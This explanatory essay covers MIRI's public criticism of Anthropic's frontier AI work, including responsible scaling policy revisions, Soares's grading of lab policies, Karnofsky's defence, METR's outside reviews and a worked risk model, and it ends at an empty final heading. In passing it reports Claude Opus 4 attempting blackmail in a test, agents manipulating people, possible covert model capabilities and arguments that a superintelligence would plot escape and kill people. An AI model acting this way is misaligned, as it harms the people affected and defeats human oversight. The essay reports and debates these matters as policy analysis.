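# MIRI's case for publicly criticizing Anthropic and other safety-branded AI labs

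## What MIRI wants and what Anthropic says it is for

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is an American nonprofit founded in 2000 that now works mainly on policy and public communication about the risk that artificial intelligence will cause human extinction. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, is a frontier lab, one of the few companies that train the most capable AI models. It is also called a safety-branded lab because it says it exists partly to reduce AI risk, and no rival has a stronger reputation for caring about that risk. MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky and its president Nate Soares argue that Anthropic deserves open criticism because it is racing to build smarter-than-human AI, and that being more careful than its competitors does not excuse this. Both organizations accept that the technology could end in catastrophe. MIRI wants governments to stop everyone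 from building it, while Anthropic believes that a careful company at the front of the field makes a good outcome more likely.

### MIRI's road from building AI to stopping it

Yudkowsky founded MIRI with Brian and Sabine Atkins, and at first they wanted to bring about smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, a version of the ambition that MIRI now wants governments to forbid. According to MIRI's *2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, they assumed that a smarter-than-human intelligence would also have better morals. Yudkowsky dropped that assumption after looking into it, and around 2003 MIRI turned to what the field now calls alignment, the problem of making an AI system reliably pursue what its builders intend.

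From about 2006 to 2012, MIRI mostly built up communities of people who cared about threats to humanity's survival. In 2013 it moved to Agent Foundations, a theoretical alignment program on how an idealized reasoner would form beliefs and make decisions, and in 2017 to a set of more engineering-heavy ideas. Soares wrote in December 2020 that the 2017 push had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it at the center of their efforts. MIRI spent the next two years looking for a better plan and writing up its views, which were bleak. In late 2021 Yudkowsky called the situation "incredibly grim" and saw no way out of it "through hard work alone".

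By December 2024 MIRI had concluded that two decades of this research, including its own, had gone "far too slowly to prevent disaster". That conclusion depends on how much time is left. In a poll in the fall of 2023, most of MIRI's researchers estimated how long it would take to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most mental work at least as well as people. The median answer was nine years and the mean was 14.6, with one outlier at 52.

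The failure of MIRI's own programs is weaker evidence than it may seem that alignment can't be solved in time. A commenter on the 2024 update estimated that perhaps ten to twenty people had tried original approaches to alignment, many of them with similar starting assumptions. The commenter pointed out that physicists of the late nineteenth century spent decades searching for the ether because they shared a wrong idea of absolute rest, and that the field moved very fast once Einstein gave the idea up. On this view, MIRI may have mistaken a shortage of good concepts for a problem that nobody can solve in time. MIRI allows that a breakthrough could come from an unexpected direction but is not willing to plan on one.

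### The 2024 Mission and Strategy Update

Malo Bourgon, who had succeeded Soares as chief executive, published the update in January 2024. It set out three objectives that MIRI had adopted the year before. The top priority is policy, where MIRI wants to raise the probability that the major governments agree to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI. Communications comes second and supports the policy goal by explaining MIRI's view of the situation to a broad audience and making it more normal to talk about extinction. Research, which was MIRI's main work for most of its history, comes last, and part of it now supports the other two objectives.

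Several events in 2023 prompted the change. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 impressed some of MIRI's staff more than they had expected, and made them think it more plausible that world-destroying AGI was few or no further technical advances away. The public reaction was a more pleasant surprise. In March Yudkowsky published an article in *TIME* that called for a worldwide shutdown of large AI projects. It was the magazine's most visited page for a week and, as Harlan Stewart reported in MIRI's April 2024 newsletter, led to worried questions at a White House press briefing. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited scientists in the field, spoke publicly about the danger. The chief executives of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic joined hundreds of others in signing a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. In December Bourgon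 attended a forum at the US Senate, where the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, opened by asking the sixteen guests for their "p(doom)", their probability that AI leads to a doomsday scenario.

All this showed that people would listen, but not that governments would act. Bourgon wrote that policy efforts of this kind seemed "very unlikely to save us", and that MIRI pursued them because every other plan it knew of seemed even less likely to succeed. MIRI's hope in a technical solution had fallen, and its hope in politics had risen from a very low level until politics seemed the more likely of the two to work.

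MIRI wants governments to agree to and enforce an international halt with no fixed end date. It would last until humanity's understanding of these systems had "drastically changed" and developers could keep them out of the hands of malicious or reckless people. MIRI cites Yudkowsky's *TIME* article for the minimum such a halt requires, which is an indefinite worldwide moratorium on new large training runs (the long computations that produce a new model). MIRI does not want the halt to be permanent. Bourgon writes that it would be an "enormous tragedy" if humanity never developed superintelligence, AI much more capable than humans at essentially all mental work. He also notes that regulators may struggle to tell when it is safe to lift a halt. To avoid this problem, Soares proposes that researchers give up on building AGI from scratch and work on enhancing human intelligence or emulating human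 brains in software, where the risks are lower and success is easier to recognize.

If governments lack the will for a moratorium, MIRI's fallback is an "off switch". States would build the legal and technical capacity to shut down a dangerous project, or the whole field, and decide later whether to use it. A government could support this without accepting MIRI's forecast, because it only has to agree that it might one day want the option. MIRI also thought this groundwork would be useful if an AI disaster short of extinction alarmed policymakers.

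In the footnotes of the update, Lisa Thiergart, who managed MIRI's research program, disagreed with the new order of priorities. She thought that research was MIRI's greater advantage in the medium to long term, and that technical arguments for scientific advisers, regulators and lab decision-makers were needed more than philosophical arguments for the public. Over the following one to three years, she expected influencing lab leaders to achieve more than regulation. Her disagreement was about method, but it bears on Anthropic because an organization that hopes to persuade a lab's leaders has reasons to be careful about how it criticizes them in public.

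### Why a halt sets MIRI against every frontier lab

A halt would forbid the main thing that frontier labs do, which alone would put MIRI at odds with all of them. The deeper reason for the conflict is what MIRI expects to happen if one of them succeeds. *The Problem* (2024), on MIRI's website, reports its research scientists' view that smarter-than-human AI will be an unprecedented catastrophe if it arrives this decade. In a version that staff posted on the forum LessWrong, also titled *The Problem*, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) state the condition more exactly. They expect humanity to die out if researchers build superintelligence while the field's knowledge and techniques are still much like today's. All the labs share this state of the science, so a lab can have better security, more testing and more conscientious staff than its rivals and still not know how to build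 superintelligence that humanity would survive.

Suppose that a careless lab that built superintelligence would cause extinction 99 times in 100, and a careful lab 95 times. Putting the careful lab in the lead would then remove about 4 percent of the danger, while a halt that held would remove nearly all of it. If the figures were instead 25 and 5, the same change of leader would remove four-fifths of the danger, and wanting the careful lab in front would seem sensible. MIRI believes that the world is close to the first case, and much of its quarrel with Anthropic follows from that belief. In the discussion below the 2024 update, a respondent who speaks of MIRI as "we" conceded that without the premise that alignment will not be solved in time, they would be "much less gung-ho about government intervention".

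None of this singles out Anthropic. Bourgon's update mentions the company once, as one of those whose chief executives signed the statement on extinction, which he counts among the hopeful signs. The strategy alone would be equally consistent with MIRI ignoring the labs and talking only to governments. The case for criticizing Anthropic has to come from other texts, nearly all of them later. In April 2024 Stewart announced a new MIRI team that would, among other things, investigate the limitations of responsible scaling policies, a kind of safety policy Anthropic had pioneered, and research possible amendments to them. The next month MIRI (2024) published a strategy for its public communications. Soares had graded the labs' safety policies in 2023, and he has since gone much further. *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, published under his forum name (So8res, 2026), charges the company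 with failing to act sensibly by its own leaders' view of the world. He writes there for himself, so the essay does not state MIRI's position in the way that the 2024 update does.

### Anthropic's reasons for working at the frontier

Dario Amodei and a group of colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021. They had helped start the race that now worries them. In *Core views on AI safety* (2023), Anthropic says that several of its founders had worked out scaling laws, which show that AI models improve predictably with more data and computing power, and that this team then led the training of OpenAI's GPT-3. Anthropic also acknowledges there, as MIRI might, that no one yet knew how to train very powerful AI systems to be "robustly helpful, honest, and harmless".

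Anthropic drew the opposite practical conclusion from that admission. It argued that safety research has to use the most capable models, because the most serious problems may appear only in systems near human level and because some safety techniques do not work on small models. It added that if large models turn out to be very dangerous, researchers will need large models to prove it. Anthropic acknowledged that a lab of this kind may speed up the technology it fears. It said it trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it, until the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed.

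Anthropic also said what it would do if it turned out to be wrong about the odds. In its optimistic scenario, existing techniques are largely sufficient. In the intermediate one, catastrophe is plausible but a large scientific effort can prevent it, and Anthropic expected to make the most difference here. In the pessimistic scenario, nobody can control a system much more capable than its makers, and Anthropic's task would be to collect the evidence and "sound the alarm". For a "near-pessimistic" world, it considered directing collective effort into safety research and halting AI progress in the meantime, which is close to what MIRI proposes. Anthropic wrote that it should act as though it might be in such a world until it had sufficient evidence that it was not. Since MIRI thinks we are plainly in such a world, much of the dispute is about what evidence would settle the matter and who has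 to produce it.

Alongside research, the other half of Anthropic's rationale is the race to the top, the theory that a responsible company at the frontier raises standards across the industry. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, distinguishes this from rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI, and he gives hiring as an example. When recruits choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies then take more interest in the practice.

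The main instrument of this theory has been the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), a set of if-then commitments that Anthropic (2023) introduced in September 2023. If a model reaches a certain level of dangerous capability, the company must have matching safeguards in place. Each pairing of capability and safeguards is an AI Safety Level (ASL). A chess program belongs to ASL-1 and the chatbots of 2023 to ASL-2, while ASL-3 is for models that substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse or show low-level autonomy. Anthropic left ASL-4 and above to be defined later. If its models outgrew its safeguards, the company would have to pause scaling them up or delay their release. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a response to the British government, calls this promise perhaps the most notable part of the policy.

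Other companies did follow, and the research organization GovAI counts eleven that have since adopted similar frameworks (*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*). This is evidence that a lab can set an example, though it leaves open whether the example was good enough. Anthropic has since loosened the scheme. Anthropic (2026) separated what it will do alone from what it recommends to the whole industry, and *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) no longer bases those recommendations on ASLs.

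Anthropic moved some way toward its critics in the fall of 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called for labs to improve their models more slowly, chiefly because AI had begun to speed up its own development. On November 30, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). But a company can keep training models while it holds back a release, and Amodei had said explicitly that pacing does not mean halting training or technical progress. He still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", though he adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe AI was impossible to build.

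## What Soares found wrong with the labs' safety policies

Before its AI Safety Summit in the fall of 2023, the British government asked seven companies to describe their safety policies in nine areas, including model testing and the security of model weights (the files that contain a trained model). Soares reviewed the answers in *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policy requests and responses*, posted on MIRI's website just before the summit. The opinions were his own, but he had help from Matthew Gray, who had read the documents more closely. They left out Inflection because it had joined the list late.

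Soares judged that none of the policies came close to being adequate. "There is no responsible scaling of frontier AI systems right now," he wrote, arguing that any technical progress toward smarter-than-human AI carried an unacceptable risk. This criticism applied especially to Anthropic, the only one of these companies that had already published a policy for responsible scaling.

### Rankings and grades

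Even so, Soares ranked Anthropic first. He preferred its policy to OpenAI's mainly because Anthropic seemed, in its RSP, to take the possibility of ASL-4, the still undefined level above ASL-3, more seriously. In an early draft he had ranked Microsoft above DeepMind, because DeepMind seemed to be trying to change the subject to short-term worries about bias. Gray changed his mind by pointing out that DeepMind had explicitly mentioned that someone might use AI to build a bioweapon, while Microsoft never brought up biological, nuclear or other catastrophic risks. Gray rated OpenAI and Anthropic about equal and saw a wider gap between DeepMind and Microsoft than Soares did.

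Fifteen researchers scored the same six companies for a Cambridge research center and gave Anthropic the highest mark (Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues, 2023, *Rapid review finds leading AI companies are not meeting UK Government best practice*).

| Company | Soares's rank | Gray's rank | Cambridge reviewers' score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1 | 1 (tied) | 82% |
| OpenAI | 2 | 1 (tied) | 74% |
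| DeepMind | 3 | 3 | 75% |
| Microsoft | 4 | 4 | 75% |
| Amazon | 5 | 5 | 58% |
| Meta | 6 | 6 | 48% |

A score of 82% earned a B on the Cambridge scale. Soares gave every company an F, adding that some deserved "a much higher F" than others. The grades differ so much because Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues checked each document against 42 practices that the government had recommended, while Soares asked whether the policies were adequate to the danger. The Cambridge scale gave two points for a practice the company met, one for a doubtful case and none for a failure. OpenAI, for example, lost marks on that scale because it had not yet published its scaling policy. But Gray praised it for admitting that current alignment techniques will not work for superintelligence, and for being willing to predict how long a solution would take, even though he thought the prediction wildly unrealistic.

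Readers can learn little about the policies from the F grade. If all progress toward smarter-than-human AI is unacceptable, no company that continues to scale can pass, whatever it writes. Soares also said he had only skimmed the policies. His argument about how they handle uncertainty is more useful, because a reader can accept it without sharing his estimate of the danger.

### The burden of proof

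The labs' default was to keep scaling, and the most conscientious of them gave vague conditions for stopping. Soares wanted developers to promise instead not to scale any further unless they really needed to, and to say in advance what would count as such a need. He called the existing arrangement "a clear recipe for disaster", though he welcomed stopping conditions as a first step and thought them better than scaling without mentioning the risks.

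The choice between scaling by default and stopping by default changes a lab's decision only when nobody can tell whether the next model is dangerous. In that case, a lab that scales by default continues unless someone proves the danger, while a lab that stops by default waits until it can show that continuing is safe. Critics of the RSP described this as a dispute over the burden of proof, and pointed out that other high-risk industries place that burden on the builder. Vague conditions add to the critic's burden, because the critic has to show both that a danger exists and that the condition covers it.

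A strict rule that reverses the burden of proof could forbid the experiments needed to satisfy it, because evidence of safety may come only from studying more capable models. The need to study such models is Anthropic's reason for working at the frontier. This risk did not trouble Soares, who wanted an indefinite pause and doubted that companies or regulators could judge progress in alignment anyway. It will matter much more to someone who expects alignment research to succeed within a few years.

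In 2023 Anthropic promised to define the tests for ASL-4 before it trained a model that reached ASL-3. Critics objected that this required Anthropic to publish a document but left its contents open. Anthropic could keep its promise by writing a standard that would take years to meet or one that it already met. Defenders replied that an RSP is a conditional pause, in which a company stops until it meets the next standard, and that this gives it a reason to prepare its safeguards early. They thought it sensible to write the standards in stages because nobody could see far enough ahead to write them all at once.

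Anthropic dropped the promise in March 2025. It explained that dangerous capabilities do not naturally fall into discrete levels, and committed instead to reconsidering its whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. Although the defenders were right that the later stages were hard to foresee, the critics had correctly predicted how little the promise would bind the company.

Anthropic did accept some of the burden of proof. From October 2024 it required an affirmative case that a model was far enough from a dangerous threshold, where it had previously relied on tests chosen in advance. In May 2025 it activated ASL-3 protections because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low, although it had no proof that the risk was high. The protections strengthened its safeguards but did not halt scaling.

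### What Soares wanted instead

Soares thought that a company's behavior matters more than its written answers, and that governments had more important things to do than collect those answers. In his view, they should limit the computing power and capabilities that labs may reach, monitor chips centrally, and indefinitely halt the development of better chips. He also thought they needed a plan for what to do if labs announce that they can't proceed safely and smaller groups are not far behind.

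His most original proposal was a panel of independent actuaries who would estimate the risk each lab imposes, separately from the value of what it offers. Their estimates would help decide whether a lab may continue. In theory, the estimates would also set an insurance premium, which the lab would pay immediately to the people it puts at risk. Soares added that a fully correct scheme would also have to hold money for future generations, since people alive today might otherwise sell off the future for a small gain.

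Reading the policies made Gray more interested in this idea. One company offered up to $15,000 to people who found flaws in its systems, and another offered $20,000, and he could not say whether the difference mattered. Still, actuaries usually price a risk from records of past losses, and there are no such records for human extinction. A panel would have to rely on the disputed arguments that divide MIRI from Anthropic, but its estimate would at least be independent of the company creating the risk.

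### How Anthropic's policy changed

Anthropic began revising the RSP within about a year. In October 2024 it reported that it had fallen short of its own rules in several ways. For example, it had finished one round of tests three days late, and some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk, and lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six.

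The change of May 14, 2025 was more awkward, because Anthropic weakened the ASL-3 security standard in the same month that it activated ASL-3 and had to meet that standard. Until then, the only attackers the standard explicitly excluded were highly sophisticated insiders whom a state had compromised. Anthropic now excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. It argued, plausibly, that neither group mattered much to the dangers at this level, because people trying to make a bioweapon were more likely to use a jailbreak (a prompt that defeats a model's safeguards) than a stolen copy of the model, and few employees could steal one.

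Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which made that change, still described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Version 3 (February 2026) dropped the unilateral form of that commitment. Anthropic reasoned that if one developer paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research.

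In Version 3.4 of Anthropic's safety policy, effective July 8, 2026, the remaining promises to delay depend on competitors. If Anthropic has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no rival will soon have one, it will delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all rivals with such models have contained the risk, it will delay until it matches them. Neither promise applies in a close race with rivals that have not contained the risk. Anthropic says it would also strongly consider pausing in other cases.

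### Karnofsky's defense

Holden Karnofsky led the rewrite. He had helped develop the idea of RSPs in 2023 with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and joined Anthropic full-time in 2025. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) defends the change, speaking for himself. He points out that Anthropic could always revise the RSP, and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. METR's original proposal contained such an escape clause. Karnofsky had wanted RSPs to make companies build safeguards quickly, to try out practices that regulators could later require, and to spread agreement about the risks. A voluntary pause was never a core goal. He concedes that people could easily mistake the RSP for a binding promise to stop, and says Anthropic is responsible for that impression.

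Karnofsky thought computer security requirements had made the old commitment unworkable. It implied that Anthropic would have to protect its more advanced models from theft by state-backed hackers, and the company's leaders saw a reasonable chance that this requirement would apply within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to meet it in time except by pausing development, potentially for years, or accepting limits that would slow it just as much. He also thought it had been unrealistic to expect ASL-3 security to stop sophisticated employees.

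He doubts that one company pausing alone would do any good. Some rivals would treat the pause as an opportunity, and governments would probably not be alarmed, because there is a wide "grey zone" in which a company can't show that risk is low or convince others that it is high. A company that paused in this zone would seem to be raising a false alarm. Nine months after activating ASL-3, for example, Anthropic still had no compelling evidence that the risk in question was high, despite a well-resourced randomized trial.

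The commitment would have forced Anthropic to stop or slow down if it declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, so Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that the model had not. He does not think Anthropic made unreasonable calls. But two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic acknowledged that ruling out one threshold for Claude Opus 4.6 required more subjective assessments than it would like.

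Karnofsky believes the old RSP worked when its goals were within reach. He thinks many departments would not have cooperated on making models resistant to jailbreaks without it. Version 3 therefore replaces distant requirements with a public Roadmap of ambitious but achievable goals, and adds regular Risk Reports on how dangerous Anthropic's models are. One goal was to develop an internal method that finds jailbreaks at least as well as outside bounty hunters combined. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the company reached this goal in October 2026, almost three months early. That supports Karnofsky's claim about achievable goals, though this one concerned misuse by people, not the loss of control that worries MIRI.

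Karnofsky does not rule out a unilateral pause, but he would rather decide when the time comes than promise one in advance, because he has little confidence that anyone can specify the right conditions. He also agrees that voluntary policies can't keep the risk low and that society can't leave the matter to companies.

Much of this confirms Soares's analysis. In the grey zone, what happens depends on who bears the burden of proof, and Karnofsky would generally have Anthropic continue. Soares asked in 2023 what the plan was if a lab could not proceed safely while others were close behind. Anthropic's answer in 2026 is that it may proceed if it explains why.

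### The reply about trust

Some critics objected more to what Anthropic's staff had told them about the old policy than to the new one. In the comments on Karnofsky's post, Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, said employees had told him more than a dozen times that the RSP "binds them to a mast". He cited an exchange in which Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, had rebuked a doubter and insisted that the conditions for a pause were very clear. Hubinger answered that he had described the policy as it then stood and had made no claim about whether it would change. He added that his hopes for RSPs had always depended on governments turning them into regulation, which he now thought extremely unlikely. Habryka replied that nobody has committed to pausing if they can change the commitment at any time. He made an exception for Karnofsky, whom he had found consistent.

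The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz credited Anthropic with announcing the change openly and in advance, and did not think it should pause merely because it had once said it would. But he argued that it had broken promises people relied on, and that a company should face consequences for this even when it is right to change course, because the expectation of public anger had given the promises their force. He now treats Anthropic's commitments as statements of intent, and thinks the episode has made it harder for labs and governments to trust one another's promises. GovAI thought it better, on balance, to be honest about constraints than to keep commitments on paper that a company won't follow, though it worried that other labs would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own.

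The old commitment would soon have mattered. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a securities filing of November 10, 2026, in which Anthropic disclosed that it had met its threshold for AI-assisted research that doubles the pace of AI progress. Anthropic based this on the models it expected to build, and did not consider its newest released model to have reached the threshold. According to Karnofsky, the old policy would have required a pause or slowdown at a very similar threshold. So less than nine months after the rewrite, Anthropic might well have had to choose between stopping and changing the rules in a hurry. Karnofsky can say that he saw the problem coming, while Soares can say that Anthropic removed the condition before it could take effect. Anthropic did pause general releases of new advanced models at the end of November, as Eadicicco reported, but no rule prevents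 it from resuming when it sees fit.

### METR's reviews as a test of outside assessment

METR's work on Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is the closest thing so far to Soares's panel of actuaries. In the report, Anthropic argued that its models were unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and that it was very unlikely to have missed severe and pervasive misalignment. It acknowledged that the models might have stronger covert capabilities than it believed, and that their abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as they grew. Soares fears stronger models, and an assurance that depends on limited capabilities weakens with each one.

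In November METR reviewed a different section of the report, on automated research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the mid-July models had posed a low catastrophic risk, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR had seen a private version of the report and much other confidential data. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to keep it from helping other developers. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but outsiders can't check much of the reasoning behind them.

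These reviews show that an outside body can gain access to a lab and publicly disagree with it. Amodei has since gone further and brought in embedded evaluators, who he proposed should have access like that of employees. But none of these outsiders has the role Soares had in mind for his actuaries, who would have charged a lab for the risk it imposes and helped a government decide whether the lab may continue. Under Version 3.4, Anthropic selects the reviewers with the approval of its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company's mission. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, then decide whether the risk assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead. If their decision relies heavily on the argument that other labs are just as dangerous, the board and the trust must also approve the report.

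## Whether being safer than rivals justifies joining the race

Anthropic points to its rivals to explain both why it should exist and why it may sometimes go ahead with a dangerous model. The explanation starts from the claim that smarter-than-human AI is coming whether or not any one company builds it. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Amodei wrote in a January 2026 essay that humanity was entering a "rite of passage, both turbulent and inevitable". If he is right, a careful company that stays out of the race leaves the work to people who worry less about the danger, without removing that danger.

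Anthropic also expects its research, influence and example to do good whether or not it wins the race. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, CA23 (2026) calls the strategy deeply flawed but accepts that commercial success is extremely useful for influencing policy, and that Anthropic has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices. The argument for joining the race holds if the world is in less danger with Anthropic competing than without it, even if Anthropic isn't confident that it can solve alignment.

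### Alchemists and the King's prize

Yudkowsky and Soares gave their fullest answer in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that engineers grow modern AI rather than craft it. Training adjusts hundreds of billions of numbers until the system behaves as its makers want, but nobody understands what those numbers do or knows how to give the system an exact desire. They therefore expect a mature AI to have preferences that differ from ours. They expect a superintelligence with such preferences to kill people as a side effect of using the world's resources for something else.

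Engineers usually cope with ignorance by trial and error, which Yudkowsky and Soares think will fail with AI. Engineers can test and correct an AI before it becomes powerful enough to kill everyone. Once it has that power, it must never try, because it would succeed. Every method therefore has to work the first time, under conditions in which nobody could test it. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with space probes, which engineers can't retrieve after launch. Ground control lost the Viking 1 lander when new battery software overwrote the program that pointed its antenna, which made further repairs impossible. From the Chernobyl disaster they conclude that operators who do not understand a fast, self-amplifying device should shut it down as soon as it behaves strangely. They take another warning from computer security, where an intelligent adversary can find the one case in billions that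 a designer overlooked.

A company's good intentions do not help with any of these difficulties. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the field to alchemists in the year 1100 trying to build a nuclear reactor that must work in space on the first attempt.

They address the labs' claim to be safer than their rivals in a parable. A king offers a fortune to any alchemist who can turn lead into gold, but promises to execute the whole hometown of anyone who fails. A young man wants to go because the other alchemists are less skilled and more selfish. His sister tells him to ask the city elders to stop every alchemist, including him, and concedes that he could still plan to leave if they did nothing. He immediately dismisses the idea because the elders hardly ever agree about anything. She objects partly because he never tried, a complaint Soares returned to in 2026.

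Another of the book's arguments against the safer lab does not depend on alignment being nearly impossible. A careless company that charges ahead can destroy the world even if others would have succeeded with more time. A careful lab must therefore build its own system safely, and do so early enough and with enough influence to stop the careless ones.

Yudkowsky and Soares criticize the alignment plans of Elon Musk, who hoped that an AI built to seek truth would find humans too interesting to destroy, and Yann LeCun, then at Meta, who asserted that engineers would make AI submissive. The most developed plan they had seen from the labs was "superalignment", OpenAI's 2023 proposal to have AI solve alignment. In the weak version, AI helps researchers understand what goes on inside a model. Yudkowsky and Soares welcome this, but say that detecting a plot to escape is different from knowing how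 to build a model that wouldn't form one. In the strong version, AI does all the work, and they reply that an AI smart enough to do it would already be too dangerous to trust.

That discussion mentions Anthropic neutrally, as the rival company that one of the superalignment team's two leaders joined. Others have applied the argument directly to Anthropic. *Anthropic and Dario's Dream* (2025), a LessWrong post, describes the company as honest but argues that gradual scaling, testing and interpretability (research into a model's inner workings) can reveal problems but not show how to build a system without them.

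The book's online supplement has more to do with Anthropic. Its *Resources for Chapter 11* discusses reasons people give for advancing the frontier even if the outlook is grim. Elsewhere the supplement lists six kinds of bad behavior as evidence that AI systems have alien drives. Three of them, including Claude Opus 4's attempts at blackmail, involve Anthropic's models or a test that Anthropic designed. Amodei has counted Anthropic's publicity about blackmail among the drawbacks it accepts for the sake of openness. So MIRI's leaders rely partly on the kind of evidence that Anthropic says a safety-minded lab at the frontier can provide.

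On September 16, 2026, Yudkowsky wrote about Anthropic again in a text for the book's first anniversary. In it, Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien (2026) wrote that Anthropic had "stumbled upon nation-state-level hacking ability" in its Mythos model by March. They described Project Glasswing, which the company announced in April, as an attempt to forestall a cybersecurity crisis. They also mentioned an incident in which Anthropic's agents had manipulated people, but described much more extensive trouble at OpenAI. The word "stumbled" suggests that Anthropic did not foresee the ability, though the company did notice it and respond.

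### Soares on the duty to change the circumstances

In his November 2026 essay, posted as So8res, Soares is less categorical than the book's title. He asks whether it can be moral to build something that threatens everyone's life on the grounds that you think you can do it more safely than the competition, and whether being paid billions changes the answer. He writes that he has no confident answer, but he is confident that anyone who takes the job has "an even greater responsibility" to do everything in their power to change the circumstances that seem to require it.

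This is a better argument against Anthropic than a flat prohibition, because it accepts the company's own description of its position. If Amodei can't stop the train, as lab leaders like to say, he should at least be telling everyone that it needs stopping. Soares calls Anthropic's public communications "slimy" and cites a September 2026 television interview as an example. Anderson Cooper asked Amodei whether he earnestly believed that AI could kill all humans. According to Soares, Amodei changed the subject to Jacob Coxon, who had recently resigned from Anthropic, and insisted that Coxon was not mainly worried about Anthropic. Coxon disavowed that claim almost immediately. In Soares's account, Amodei came closest to answering when he said that the "chance that things go wrong" was "not all that high".

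Amodei had earlier put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25 percent. He may not consider that high, but a viewer could not have guessed it from the interview. A longtime MIRI employee has proposed a fairer test than any single interview. The test is whether an uninformed person would learn how dangerous the situation is from Anthropic's average statement, weighted by how prominently the company displays it. The employee thinks Anthropic fails, and cites Amodei's advice to lawmakers to approach "abstract and distant" long-term risks indirectly, through more immediate ones.

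Soares ends by describing what Anthropic might look like if it lived up to its ideals. His standard is demanding but does not require the company to close. Much like the sister in the parable, he thinks a lab that builds superintelligence should put all its power into removing the need for anyone to build it. To meet that standard, the lab would have to say plainly what it fears and work for a halt even if it expects to fail.

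### An illustration with invented numbers

Whether the results of joining the race can justify it depends partly on how joining affects the chance of a halt. The following figures are invented, only to show how the parts of the argument fit together. Suppose an international halt has a 20 percent chance of happening if the safer lab stays out, and that a halt carries no risk. Without a halt, somebody builds superintelligence, and the safer lab, if it has joined, has a one-in-three chance of building it first.

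Suppose the risk of disaster is 15 percent if the safer lab wins the race and 30 percent if another lab does. If the safer lab stays out, there is a 20 percent chance of a halt, so the total risk is 80 percent of 30 percent, or 24 percent. If it enters and no halt comes, it has a one-in-three chance of winning, so the risk is a third of 15 percent plus two-thirds of 30 percent, or 25 percent. A 4 percent chance of a halt would lower that to 24 percent, the same as staying out. Entering therefore lowers the total risk only if the chance of a halt stays above 4 percent.

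Now let the two risks be 95 and 98 percent.

| | Caution halves the risk | Caution barely helps |
|---|---|---|
| Risk if the safer lab wins | 15% | 95% |
| Risk if another lab wins | 30% | 98% |
| Total risk if the safer lab stays out | 0.8 × 30% = 24% | 0.8 × 98% = 78.4% |
| Risk if it enters and no halt comes | (15% + 2 × 30%) ÷ 3 = 25% | (95% + 2 × 98%) ÷ 3 = 97% |
| Chance of a halt at which entering breaks even | 1 − 24 ÷ 25 = 4% | 1 − 78.4 ÷ 97 ≈ 19.2% |

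In the second case, entering makes things worse if it lowers the chance of a halt by only about 0.8 percentage points. This result depends on how much safer the lab is in proportion to its rivals, not on the high level of danger. With risks of 48 and 96 percent, the break-even point would still be 4 percent, because the safer lab would still halve the risk. Gioino (2026) reports in *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn’t added to his 401(k) in a decade* that Soares thinks it more likely than not that humanity doesn't have ten years left. That is far gloomier than Amodei's 25 percent, but the harder question for Anthropic is how much its own caution changes the odds.

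The model leaves out most of what the two sides argue about. It assumes that entry does not affect how rivals behave. If Anthropic's example reduced rivals' risk from 30 to 27 percent, the risk without a halt would fall to 23 percent, and entering would be worth it even if it eliminated any chance of a halt. But if the extra competition made every lab rush and raised the risks by a fifth, to 18 percent for Anthropic and 36 percent for its rivals, the risk without a halt would be 30 percent. Entering would then help only if it made a halt more likely.

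The model also leaves out what happens after somebody wins. Other labs may build their own superintelligence later, so the 15 percent has to include that danger too. CA23 expects Anthropic to have less than a month's lead for alignment research when it matters, which would leave little time to use its extra caution. A halt would also have dangers, such as secret projects. Some critics reject the calculation's assumption that only avoiding disaster counts. They say that competing to build something likely to kill everyone is wrong even when a calculation favors it, partly because people in a race are bad at such calculations. Defenders answer that few people want their country to give up its nuclear weapons while its enemies keep theirs. The critics reply that if a company worth billions shut down for fear of causing extinction, the shock could make a halt more likely.

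### Amodei's answer

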